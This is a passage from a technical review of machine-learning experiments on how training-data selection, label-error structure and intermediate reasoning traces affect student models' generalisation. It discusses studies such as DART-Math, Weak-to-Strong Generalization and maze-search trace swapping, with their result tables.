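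The same paper compares training with and without the second pass. Removing duplicates cut the dataset from about 400,000 examples to about 47,000 and improved GSM8K accuracy for three of four models. A 13-billion-parameter model, for example, rose from 46.9% to 49.1%. The fourth model fell from 43.6% to 41.7%. Both datasets used the same questions and generator, so the comparison is close to a test of the number of targets per question. However, the models trained on the larger dataset also received about eight times as many updates, and GSM8K was the only test.

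### One hundred easy and one hundred hard problems

Suppose procedures A and B each write one solution to the same 200 problems, half of them easy and half hard. (The numbers are invented.) A filter then removes every wrong answer:

| | Easy problems kept | Hard problems kept | Total | Share that is hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 185 | 49% |
| B | 95 | 30 | 125 | 24% |

Both datasets are now 100% correct, and they agree on the answer to every problem they share. If A's student does better on unfamiliar hard problems, that may be simply because it trained on three times as many hard ones, a difference that checking only the labels would miss. The result therefore doesn't show that A's way of solving problems taught the student anything that B's would not.

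To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that A solved every problem that B solved. Each common remedy then gives a different pair of training sets, and answers a different question:

| Remedy | Training sets compared | What the comparison estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the intersection | A's and B's targets for the same 95 easy and 30 hard problems | The effect of the targets' text on problems that both solve |
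| Reweight by difficulty | A's 185 targets against B's 125, with B's hard ones counted three times | The effect of A over B if B's 30 hard problems can stand in for A's 90 |
| Fill gaps from a common source | All 200 problems in both sets, with human solutions replacing 15 failures by A and 75 by B | The effect of choosing A or B when people handle the failures |
| Apply A's filter to B's labels | A's and B's targets for the 185 problems that A solved, 60 of them wrong in B's set | The effect of B's text and B's errors together, on A's problems |
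| Apply a random filter of equal severity | A's targets for B's 125 problems against A's targets for a random 125 of A's 185 | The effect of which problems are lost, apart from how many |
| Fix the number of targets per problem | All 200 problems in both sets, after as many attempts as necessary | The effect of choosing between versions of A and B with far more attempts |

Reweighting takes little effort, but its benefits are easy to overrate. Counting B's hard problems three times gives the hard group as much weight as it has in A's set, but the student still trains on only 30 different hard problems. These are probably the easier ones, since B solved them. Reweighting within narrower bands of difficulty helps until some band contains no targets from B, because there is then nothing in that band to reweight.

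Filling gaps with human solutions gives the two sets different mixtures of authors. Human solutions make up 7.5% of A's set and 37.5% of B's, mostly on hard problems. An experimenter can avoid this by using the human solution in both sets whenever either generator fails. Each set then has 125 targets from its own generator and the same 75 from people. The replacement answers also have to come from a source independent of the arms. Shi and colleagues used the partly trained student to fill the gaps left by their confidence threshold. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 18.2% without filtering to about 34% with it, and to 35.2% after the refill. Refilling this way is useful for training a better model, but the final dataset has two generators.

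*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a partial form of gap-filling for programming agents. The student trains on the teacher's failed attempts, but the loss covers only the good steps. This method resolved 32.2% of the issues in a software benchmark, compared with 30.9% for ordinary rejection sampling. The paper includes no generalisation study.

Fixing the number of targets works if the generator eventually succeeds. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a schedule of two attempts per problem, then ten for those still unsolved, then 100. If B solves each hard problem on 30% of its attempts, 13 attempts per problem will solve 99% of them. But if B can't solve 70 of the problems, no schedule will help. Late successes may also be lucky guesses with poor reasoning, like those that spoiled STaR's high-temperature samples.

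Swapping filters gives the clearest account of where a gap comes from. Write $Y(g, s)$ for the out-of-distribution failure rate of a student trained on generator $g$'s targets for the problems that $s$ solved. The total difference then splits in two:

$$Y(A,A) - Y(B,B) = [Y(A,A) - Y(A,B)] + [Y(A,B) - Y(B,B)]$$

The first bracket gives the effect of removing the problems that B failed while keeping A's writing, and the second gives the effect of changing the writing on the remaining problems. All three students train on correct labels. Splitting the total in the other order requires $Y(B,A)$, and therefore 60 correct targets that B never produced. A random filter can separate the first bracket into the effect of having less data and the effect of losing those particular problems. I would choose this combination over any single remedy, although the result still depends on the order of the split.

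### Agreement is also a selection

Keeping only the problems on which A and B agree matches the labels, but which problems remain depends on both procedures. In the example, A and B agree on 125 problems, 24% of them hard. If we replace B with a procedure C that solves 95 easy and 80 hard problems, all of which A also solves, A and C agree on 175 problems, 46% of them hard. A's student now trains on a different dataset, although A has not changed. If the gap between A and C is larger than the gap between A and B, the increase may come entirely from the change in problems rather than from how C works.

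The selection can also act within a difficulty group. If A solves some hard problems only because it breaks them into parts, B will tend to fail on those problems, and the agreement rule will remove them. The remaining problems are those where A's method mattered least. A small difference between students trained on this subset is therefore weak evidence that the method makes no difference on the full set.

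Comparisons on the subset are still valid. Both students see the same questions, so if the training set-up is also the same, a reliable difference between them comes from the targets. But the result may not hold for problems outside the subset. Similarly, a medical study restricted to patients who would have survived under either of two treatments can be used to compare the survivors' health, but not to determine which treatment is better overall.

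An experiment that compares several procedures should use the same subset of questions for all of them, not a different subset for each pair. It is better still to choose the questions before any procedure has answered them and pay people to supply any missing targets. If that isn't possible, an experimenter can see how much the selection matters by training one more student on all of A's correct targets and comparing it with the student trained on A's targets for the agreed questions.

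### Experiments that change the coverage

Experiments that vary only coverage and then test out of distribution are hard to find. The most informative is in *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which begins by examining a widely used dataset built by rejection sampling. The dataset contained no new solution for 51.1% of the hardest MATH training problems.

They then used a single generator to write three datasets of about 590,000 examples each, from the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. The ordinary version made the same number of attempts at every question. The uniform version aimed for 40 correct solutions per question, and the hard-weighted version collected more for questions that the generator often failed, up to 192. Students trained on each dataset took four mathematics tests from other sources, including college textbooks and olympiads. The average scores on those four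 tests were as follows:

| Student's base model | Ordinary | Uniform | Hard-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.2% | 24.6% | 26.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 22.5% | 26.1% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 37.1% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 36.9% | 37.3% | 37.6% |

Changing how many correct solutions each question received raised the scores of the two smaller general models by about five points, even though the generator stayed the same. If an experiment compared two generators without controlling this number, a gap of the same size could easily appear and be mistaken for an effect of how the generators reason. The gain was only two points for the model with extensive mathematical pretraining and less than one for the largest model. On GSM8K, an easier test, the hard-weighted students all scored 0.6 to 1.4 points below the ordinary ones.

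The design is imperfect because the extra solutions to hard questions are new texts, often sampled at an adjusted temperature and probably longer. The datasets included the original human solutions, so the experiment tests changes in proportions more than the complete loss of questions. Tong and colleagues also added at least one generated solution for every question to the ordinary dataset. This did not help much on MATH, which suggests that hard questions need many solutions rather than one.

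Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, came closer to holding the targets themselves fixed. Their students, which answer questions about images, went through five rounds of training on their own correct responses. One arm kept at most four responses per question, and another repeated responses until every solved question had eight. The final scores for a 7-billion-parameter student on the two out-of-distribution tests were:

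| | MathVerse | We-Math |
|---|---|---|
| All correct responses | 27.8% | 52.4% |
| At most four per question | 28.6% | 52.1% |
| Repeated up to eight | 30.1% | 52.6% |

Repeating responses raised the score by 2.3 points on one test and by almost nothing on the other. In the first round, the two arms could differ only in how often each response appeared. From the second round on, each student wrote its own responses, so the targets diverged. Repetition also added updates to each round. A question that the student never solved had no response to repeat, so neither arm restored it to the training data.

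Other recent work compares filtered with unfiltered data but lets the amount of training change. In *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), filtering a fixed set of distilled answers by difficulty or length lowered performance. The paper attributes this to lost variety, but the filters also reduced the amount of data. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports little change in the share of held-out coding tasks solved within several attempts, even though the correctness filter removed 72% of the candidate targets on one of three benchmarks. As the paper notes, filtering also changed which tasks remained and how many updates the student received. Each arm also had only one training seed. Results can also depend on the measure. The filter in *TailSFT* (2026), which gives less priority to examples the student already fits, usually matched or improved the share of problems solved within 16 attempts but slightly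 lowered the share solved on the first attempt.

Keeping the number of updates constant is not difficult. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) compares filtered and unfiltered prompts across three seeds, with 768 updates in every run. Dropping the filter lowered performance by 0.9 points on one model and 1.8 on another. However, the experiment trained a small intervention on a model's internal activations rather than the model itself, and it had no out-of-distribution test.

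An experiment on pretraining data gives the clearest example of why a random control is useful. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares two filters with random selection, using two data sources and two model sizes. One filter beat random selection by 1.2 to 3.3 points on the tasks it targeted and by 0.9 to 1.7 points on other tasks. The other filter, DSIR, stayed within half a point of random selection on the targeted tasks but fell 1.3 to 4.4 points below it on the others. Testing only the targeted tasks would not have shown this drop. Pretraining documents have no separate questions and targets, so these numbers don't apply directly to fine-tuning, but the same control would work there.

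## Experiments that match the error rate but not the errors

A comparison of procedures needs datasets whose answers agree question by question. When wrong answers stay in the training data, the simplest way to make two datasets comparable is to match their error rates, but the errors can still fall on different questions. For example, if 10% of the answers in each dataset are wrong, but the errors are random in one and cover every division problem in the other, a student trained on the second never sees a correct division.

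### Why random errors tend to average out

Take a task with two possible labels, +1 and −1. Let $y^*(x)$ be the correct label for input $x$, and suppose that a procedure flips it with probability $\eta(x)$. The average label at $x$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde y \mid x] = (1 - 2\eta(x))\,y^*(x)$$

If $\eta$ is 0.1 everywhere, the average is 0.8 times the correct label, so it has the right sign for every input. A student that averages over many similar inputs will predict the correct label, and the errors only increase the amount of data it needs. If $\eta$ is 1 on division problems and 0 elsewhere, the average has the wrong sign on every division problem, and more data makes the student more confident in the wrong answer.

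Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, estimate how much data random errors cost. They value each noisy label at a fraction $\lambda$ of a correct one:

$$\lambda = \frac{I(Y;\tilde Y)}{H(Y)}$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the information in a correct label and $I(Y;\tilde Y)$ is the part that remains in the noisy one. With two equally common classes and 27.2% random flips, $\lambda$ is about 0.16, so 50,000 noisy labels are equivalent to roughly 7,800 correct ones. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a model that labels images usually makes the same mistake on similar images, so adding more of its labels can't reduce the error below a certain level.

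The averaging argument also depends on the student actually averaging. A network large enough to memorise its training set can fit every wrong label individually, and then we can't use the argument to predict what the network will do on new inputs.

### Networks that memorise their labels

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, tested this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes into "animal" and "object", then relabeled each cat as "object" with probability 30%. Since cats make up a tenth of the images, 3% of all labels were wrong. They trained a large image network until it fitted all 50,000 training labels, including the wrong ones.

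On new images, the network labeled roughly 30% of cats as objects and handled the other animals largely as before, even though the word "cat" never appeared in its training. Because 70% of the training cats were correctly labeled "animal", that was still the best prediction for any cat, so the network did worse than the averaging argument suggests. It behaved more as if it were drawing labels at random in the proportions found in its training data.

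The pattern held in other versions of the experiment. Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled one CIFAR-10 class as another with a probability they varied from 0 to 1, and the error rate on test images stayed close to the rate in training. An averaging student would have switched abruptly from almost no errors to almost all errors as the probability passed one half. In another version, they relabelled images from all ten classes. Each image had a 50% chance of keeping its label and 20% and 30% chances of getting the labels of two particular other classes, which depended on its original class. The network's mistakes on test images followed almost the same probabilities.

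They summarise these results in a conjecture:

$$(L(x), f(x)) \approx (L(x), y)$$

$L$ sorts inputs into groups that the same kind of network could learn to tell apart, $f(x)$ is the trained network's output, and $y$ is the label from the noisy source. Within each group, the outputs on new inputs should occur in about the same proportions as the training labels. The cat result disappeared with a simpler network that couldn't reliably tell cats from dogs, and with a network whose training was stopped before it had fitted the wrong labels.

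The cat experiment has no second arm with the same 3% of errors spread over all classes. If the conjecture holds, a student trained in that arm would get about 3% of each class wrong. The two students would then have nearly the same overall accuracy, and only a breakdown by class would show that the first gets almost a third of cats wrong. An experimenter who matched the error rate and compared only average scores could wrongly conclude that the errors made no difference.

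All of these tests used images from the same source as the training data. Random errors that look harmless there can do harm on other data. Models that do better on familiar inputs usually also do better on unfamiliar ones, but Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this relationship can reverse when a model memorises label noise and the inputs contain many nuisance features, meaning features irrelevant to the task.

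Their largest experiment used satellite images labelled with one of 30 kinds of object. In the training data, they correlated the geographic region with the label and corrupted each label with probability 0.5. They trained more than 400 networks and tested them on images without the added correlation. Among networks that had memorised the noisy labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar images tended to have lower accuracy on images without the correlation. The two accuracies rose together when there was no label noise and, less clearly, when early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller network prevented memorisation.

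A linear model shows how this can happen. Nothing relevant to the task distinguishes a mislabelled image from a correctly labelled one, so the student has to put weight on irrelevant details to fit it. Suppose that the student uses $k$ nuisance features. If a shift $\delta$ changes only those features, the student's score changes from $\hat w \cdot x$ to

$$\hat w \cdot (x + \delta) = \hat w \cdot x + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \hat w_i \delta_i$$

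Each term in the sum can be tiny, but if the shift tends to oppose the weights, the total grows with $k$ and eventually outweighs the original score. In Sanyal and colleagues' linear simulations, a larger dataset with the same share of noise raised accuracy on familiar inputs but lowered it on shifted ones, because there were more wrong labels to memorise.

These experiments qualify the idea that more data makes up for random errors. They don't show whether random errors are better or worse than systematic ones on unfamiliar inputs, because they varied the amount of noise instead of holding the error rate fixed and varying the structure of the noise.

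### A weak model's errors against simulated errors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did hold the rate fixed. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the people. The small model learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples, and a larger model trains on those labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

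$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Each term is a test score, and the ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on correct labels. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of 0. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model.

To find out how much this depended on the kind of error, Burns and colleagues built several label sets for each dataset, all with the same error rate as the weak model's labels. They started from the correct labels and flipped one of the following:

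- a random selection of examples
- the examples with the longest prompts
- the examples with the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the examples on which the ceiling model was most confidently correct

Generalisation varied widely between the sets. Students trained on labels with random flips often kept improving throughout training. Those trained on the weak model's own labels often improved at first, then began to reproduce its errors. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, a pattern that is easy to learn, students began to reproduce them much sooner.

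In a simpler experiment, Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers as students on a larger model's internal representation of science questions. The labels came from a weaker classifier that could use only some of the representation's features, so a student with access to all of them could in principle copy every mistake. These students scored little better than their supervisor. When the researchers replaced the weaker classifier's errors with random flips at the same rate, the students became substantially more accurate than their labels. When they added random noise to the labels of one weak classifier, the student recovered roughly that classifier's accuracy, as if it had removed the noise but kept the classifier's own mistakes.

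Whether an error is easy to copy also depends on the student. In the main experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did. The same errors can therefore be learnable for one student and closer to random noise for another.

In another test, Burns and colleagues kept the same weak labels but changed the inputs. Each prompt now included the weak model's answer and asked what the student thought. Copying the supervisor then required no knowledge of the task, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. The labels and their errors had not changed, so the drop came from making the errors easier to predict from the input.

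The test examples in these experiments come from the same datasets as the training examples, so there is no out-of-distribution test. Burns and colleagues also warn that their student models may be unusually bad at copying the errors in their training labels. Future models will probably have learned a lot about human judgement, including its mistakes, so human errors could be easier for them to reproduce.

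### What later work confirmed and changed

Theoretical work mostly supports this account. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the student's limits to the weak model and the training objective, and concludes that too much training makes the student overfit the weak labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a simple case, a linear student with squared loss and unlimited data:

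$$\text{student's error} = \|f - Pf\|^2 + \|Pe\|^2$$

Here $f$ is the correct function, $e$ is the supervisor's error, and $P$ keeps only the part of a function that the student can represent. The first term is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The second is the part of the supervisor's error that the student inherits. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in the case where it can't represent the largest component of their errors and 6 in the case where it can.

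Li and Cai also show that an experimenter may be unable to tell which situation applies from the supervisors' outputs, even with unlimited unlabelled data. In another of their examples, either of two functions could be the correct one given the same outputs. A student trained on the first supervisor does better than that supervisor if one function is correct and worse if the other is. An experimenter therefore needs some correct labels to find out which errors a student will inherit.

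Xu and colleagues ran the matched comparison on medical images. One set of labels came from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical figures and their captions. They made the other set by randomly flipping correct labels at the same nominal error rate. The students also trained on 10 to 1,000 expert labels. The scores below are AUC, the probability that a student ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and the ranges cover the different numbers of expert labels.

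| Images | Error rate | BiomedCLIP's errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue, two classes | 27.2% | 0.841–0.854 | 0.938–0.958 |
| Skin lesions, eight classes | 20.5% | 0.592–0.738 | 0.782–0.813 |
| Chest X-rays, 15 labels per image | 28.3% | 0.619–0.627 | 0.575–0.600 |

The first two rows are consistent with Burns and colleagues, with large gaps, but the third shows the opposite. Many findings on chest X-rays are rare. Hernias, for example, appear in 0.2% of images. Among 1,000 images with two real hernias, random flips at 28.3% would add about 280 false ones. BiomedCLIP labeled X-rays only by whether they looked abnormal, which gives at least some information about most diseases.

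I put less weight on the chest X-ray result than on the other two because its error rates are less closely matched. The 28.3% is BiomedCLIP's error rate on one question, whether the X-ray is abnormal, while the random flips apply to 15 separate labels. Still, random errors are clearly not always the less harmful kind. When one class is rare, randomly flipped labels can outnumber the correct ones in that class.

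In language models, the size of the effect depends heavily on how one measures it. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

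A common test asks whether the model finds the correct solution more probable than one particular wrong solution. This favours the correct solution whenever errors can take many forms. With ten equally likely errors, a model that only copied the training frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05, so it would pass every time without any preference for the truth. Krestnikov instead compared the correct solution with all the possible wrong ones together:

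$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that copies frequencies scores 50% on this stricter measure. The models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the false rules. On the common test, the same models scored 87.4% against random errors. Models with 26 million parameters or fewer showed no preference for correct solutions on the stricter measure, although part of their shortfall came from the probability they assigned to solutions absent from the corpus.

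Another of Krestnikov's experiments kept the list of possible wrong solutions fixed and changed only how the corpus chose among them. When larger models could learn to predict the choice, the correct solution's share fell from 55% to 43%. This supports the idea that predictable errors are harder to ignore, but there are exceptions. One false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, left the correct solution with a 55.6% share. The main measurements used training problems, so they show which answers the models preferred on familiar questions, not how they generalised.

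### Labels that look wrong to people

Counting errors requires deciding what an error is, and a student may have information that the person counting doesn't. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built an extreme case in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They chose a new class for each CIFAR-10 training image, changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned the image to that class, and gave the image the new label. A picture that people would still recognise as a dog might now have the label "cat".

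They trained new networks on these images and tested them on normal, correctly labelled ones. When the new classes were random, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a second version, each class was always replaced by a specific other class, so the visible content of the images consistently pointed to the wrong answer. A network that relied on that content would have misclassified almost every test image, but accuracy was 43.7%.

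Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the tiny changes carry real information about the classes, which networks can use and people can't see. They acknowledge Gabriel Goh's finding that in the random version, a small amount of the accuracy can come from visible features that the changes happened to strengthen. They also acknowledge that the result doesn't hold for every change that fools a classifier, because Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network can't learn a good rule.

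A person would judge nearly all of these labels wrong, but the students still learned a usable rule because the labels fitted a pattern in the altered pixels. A dataset with the same number of random mistakes and no altered pixels would look equally bad to a person but produce very different students.

### What equal accuracy leaves open

In the experiments of Burns and colleagues on language tasks, and in those on medical images, each target is only a class label or a set of them. The effect comes from which inputs have wrong labels, and anyone with the correct answers could find those inputs in the dataset. So although a weak model and a random flipper produce targets differently, these results are not evidence that the procedure matters in itself.

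People who think that only the data matter can therefore accept all of these findings. They still matter to a developer choosing between two labellers, because a labeller with a higher error rate may produce a better student if its errors are harder to learn. They also matter to anyone comparing procedures at equal accuracy, because on the tissue images a difference in errors alone changed AUC by about 0.1. A gap of that size between two students would not be evidence that they had picked up anything else from their generators.

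With longer targets, an experimenter could try to rule out this explanation by giving both datasets the same wrong final answers on the same questions, for example by asking the second generator to write solutions that lead to the first generator's mistakes. But a model asked to justify a wrong answer may write quite differently from one that made the mistake itself, so matching the errors this way could change the reasoning. Dropping every question that either generator got wrong avoids that problem but changes the mix of questions.

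The evidence about unfamiliar inputs also has a gap. Burns et al. and Xu et al. matched error rates but tested on familiar kinds of input, while Sanyal et al. tested on unfamiliar ones but didn't compare kinds of error at the same rate. Combining the two designs would take fairly little work, and the result is hard to predict. Systematic errors usually did more harm than random ones on familiar inputs, but the damage from memorising random errors may not show until the inputs change.

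## Experiments that keep the answers and change the intermediate steps

When a training target includes a trace, the intermediate steps before the answer, an experimenter can replace the trace and keep the question and final answer the same. A difference between two students trained on different traces then cannot come from the selection of questions or the pattern of errors in the final answers.

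For Beth's cookie problem, whose answer is 6, the usual versions look like this:

| Trace | What comes before the answer 6 |
|---|---|
| Correct | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96, 96 ÷ 16 = 6 |
| Absent | Nothing |
| Swapped | The correct working for some other problem, say the price of three train tickets |
| Shuffled | The tokens of the correct working in random order |
| Wrong | 4 + 2 = 6 dozen, 6 × 12 = 72, and then 6 anyway |

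Write $r$ for the trace and $a$ for the final answer. The training loss on one example splits into two terms:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r, a \mid x) = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, r)$$

A correct trace nearly reveals the answer, so the student can lower the second term by learning to copy the last result. A swapped trace contains no information about the answer, so the student has to work out $a$ from the question, although the trace's tokens may still give it room for extra computation. At test time, each student writes its own trace. On an unfamiliar problem, a student trained on correct traces may write a bad one and copy a wrong result from it, whereas training on swapped traces does not reward a student for relying on the trace.

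Swapping only reassigns the traces, so both datasets contain the same traces, with the same total length, vocabulary and format. Removing the traces, by contrast, shortens every target and means the student also has to answer without any working at test time, which was the difficulty with Cobbe and colleagues' comparison.

All these designs isolate the effect of the steps that the student sees. Those steps are part of the data, so the results below are compatible with the view that only the data matter, as are results about traces that discuss cheating.

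### Search traces in mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. The model writes a list of moves, which counts as correct if every move is legal and the last one ends at the goal. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells that it has found but not yet explored, and repeatedly explores the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

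$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance from $n$ to the goal. Whenever the algorithm adds a cell to the list or finishes with one, it writes a line with the cell's coordinates and both costs. A program can check every line of such a log.

The mazes came from five generators. Wilson's algorithm, Kruskal's algorithm and randomised depth-first search make mazes without loops, and depth-first search favours long corridors. The Drunkard's Walk digs caves by wandering at random through solid wall. Searchformer-style generation, named after an earlier path-finding model, turns 30% to 50% of the cells into walls at random. Each student had about 380 million parameters and trained on 500,000 mazes, either all Wilson or all Searchformer-style. For the swapped sets, Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the traces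 among the problems. The table gives the percentage of correct plans on 1,000 test mazes of each kind:

| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no trace | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style, correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
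| Searchformer-style, swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

With Searchformer-style training, using traces swapped between mazes raised accuracy on Drunkard's Walk mazes from 62.1% to 95.4%, although the trained model never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was solving. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces help for some reason other than the meaning people read into them.

The 33-point gap is weaker evidence about unfamiliar mazes than it seems, because the same two students also differed by 33 points on new Searchformer-style mazes, the kind they had trained on. Swapping apparently helped the student learn the task in general, and the advantage carried over to similar caves but was only 5 to 9 points on the loop-free mazes. The students trained on Wilson mazes provide a better test of generalisation, because they did about equally well on new Wilson mazes. They were also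 close on Kruskal and depth-first mazes. The student trained on swapped traces had a clear lead only on Drunkard's Walk mazes, 11.7% to zero.

Swapped traces still did better than correct ones when the Searchformer-style training was repeated from different initial parameters, but the gap on Drunkard's Walk mazes narrowed to 21.5 points (87.8% versus 66.3%). A different random reassignment of the traces gave 92.5%. The repeats did not include the Wilson students, so the 11.7% comes from a single run.

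Part of the gap may arise because correct A* logs are hard to write. They can run to thousands of tokens, and the students often kept writing until they reached the 32,000-token limit without solving the maze. Across all five tests, 31.1% of responses from the Searchformer-style student trained on correct traces were malformed, compared with 4.5% for the one trained on swapped traces. The experiment did not vary this difficulty, so we can't tell how much of the gap it explains.

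In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy on new Wilson mazes was 64.7% with a quarter swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. It was higher when none or all of the traces were swapped, and the fully swapped set matched or beat the fully correct one. They take this as a sign that consistency matters more than correctness. Mixed datasets might instead do worse because they teach two ways of working and provide fewer examples of each. With half the traces swapped, 81.2% of the correct plans followed a valid trace, so that model had not simply learned to ignore its traces.

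The results changed when Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* log written out in English:

| Training traces | Wilson | Depth-first | Drunkard's Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Swapped | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

Valmeekam and colleagues describe these results as largely consistent with the others, since fine-tuning on swapped traces raised the model's score on Wilson mazes from 1.3% to 98.0%. But fine-tuning without traces did the same, so the swapped traces added nothing. On unfamiliar mazes, correct traces outperformed swapped ones by 23 and 15 points, the reverse of the earlier result. They suspect that the model's pretraining data may already have included maze problems.

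### Longer chains in school mathematics

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tried the same swap on iGSM, which generates artificial school mathematics problems. One problem gives facts about the manatees in a salt marsh and the organs in each manatee, then asks for the number of organs in the marsh. A correct trace defines one quantity per sentence and computes it from earlier ones. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so results wrap around after 22 and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 22.

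The students were GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters. They trained from scratch on problems that take up to 15 operations, and the out-of-distribution tests used problems that take 20 to 23. For the shuffled sets, Puduppully and colleagues took the first part of each trace, from 10% to 100% of its sentences, and replaced it with a block of the same tokens in random order. The rest of the trace stayed intact. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers by number of operations:

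| Training traces | Up to 15 | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| 100% shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

One zero makes every later product zero, so a model that always answers 0 scores about 15%. At 23 operations, the student trained on swapped traces scored 17.4%, barely above that baseline, while the student trained on correct traces scored 58.0%. Swapping in traces with the right number of operations didn't help (17.1%), so mismatched length doesn't explain the low score.

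Shuffling 10% of the sentences appears harmless. Its 2.1-point lead over correct traces at 23 operations is noise, because two runs on correct traces differed by 10.7 points at that length. The shuffled block covers only the first few steps, which a student can probably work out without readable steps, since the student trained without traces solved every problem of up to four operations. With 30% shuffled, accuracy at 23 operations fell to 27.8%, ten points above training without traces, and with 50% shuffled the traces no longer helped. The students trained with 75% or more shuffled mostly failed to stop writing on the longer problems, which is why they could score below always guessing zero.

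No student trained on shuffled or swapped traces ever wrote a valid trace. Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a trace can help a student compute an answer without being a correct derivation of it. Their results agree with the maze study on that point but differ on swapped traces, which worked at least as well as correct ones for most of the maze students but barely helped on long iGSM problems.

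### What could explain the disagreement

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two studies changed different things at test time. The maze study used new kinds of maze, which have a different layout in a grid of the same size, while the iGSM study used longer problems, which need more steps in sequence. Puduppully and colleagues connect this difference to the view that a trace's content matters more once the computation exceeds what the network can do internally in one pass.

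Their data support the claim about sequential steps, but unfamiliarity doesn't seem to be essential. The student trained on swapped traces solved every problem with four operations, 56.7% of those with nine and 19.9% of those with 15, all within the training range. In the maze study, students trained from scratch on swapped traces did at least as well on familiar problems as those trained on correct ones. The two studies therefore disagree even on problems like those in training, so the kind of test can't fully explain the difference.

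Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, provide more evidence about length. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to apply operations such as reversal and rotation to a row of Greek letters. After training on three-step problems, the student that wrote out its steps scored 99.3% on three-step problems and 79.3% on nine-step ones, while the student trained without steps scored 75.9% and 5.1%. This agrees with the iGSM result, but the experiment had no swapped arm, and the student trained without steps also had to answer directly at test time.

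Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of a chain with $T$ steps. In simplified form,

$$R \le C k \sum_{i=1}^{T} (R_i + d_i)$$

Here $R$ is the expected loss on the final answer, $k$ is the number of tokens in each step and $C$ is a constant. $R_i$ is the loss on step $i$ with training data, and $d_i$ is the most that this loss can change when the steps come from the new task. Longer iGSM problems mostly reuse the same small sums and products, so $d_i$ should stay small and correct traces should remain useful. A search through an open cave may look different from a search through corridors, so $d_i$ could be large, and an A* log has very many steps. This might be why the Wilson student with correct traces solved none of the caves, but that is a conjecture, because the bound only limits how large the error can be and can't be used to predict when a student will fail.

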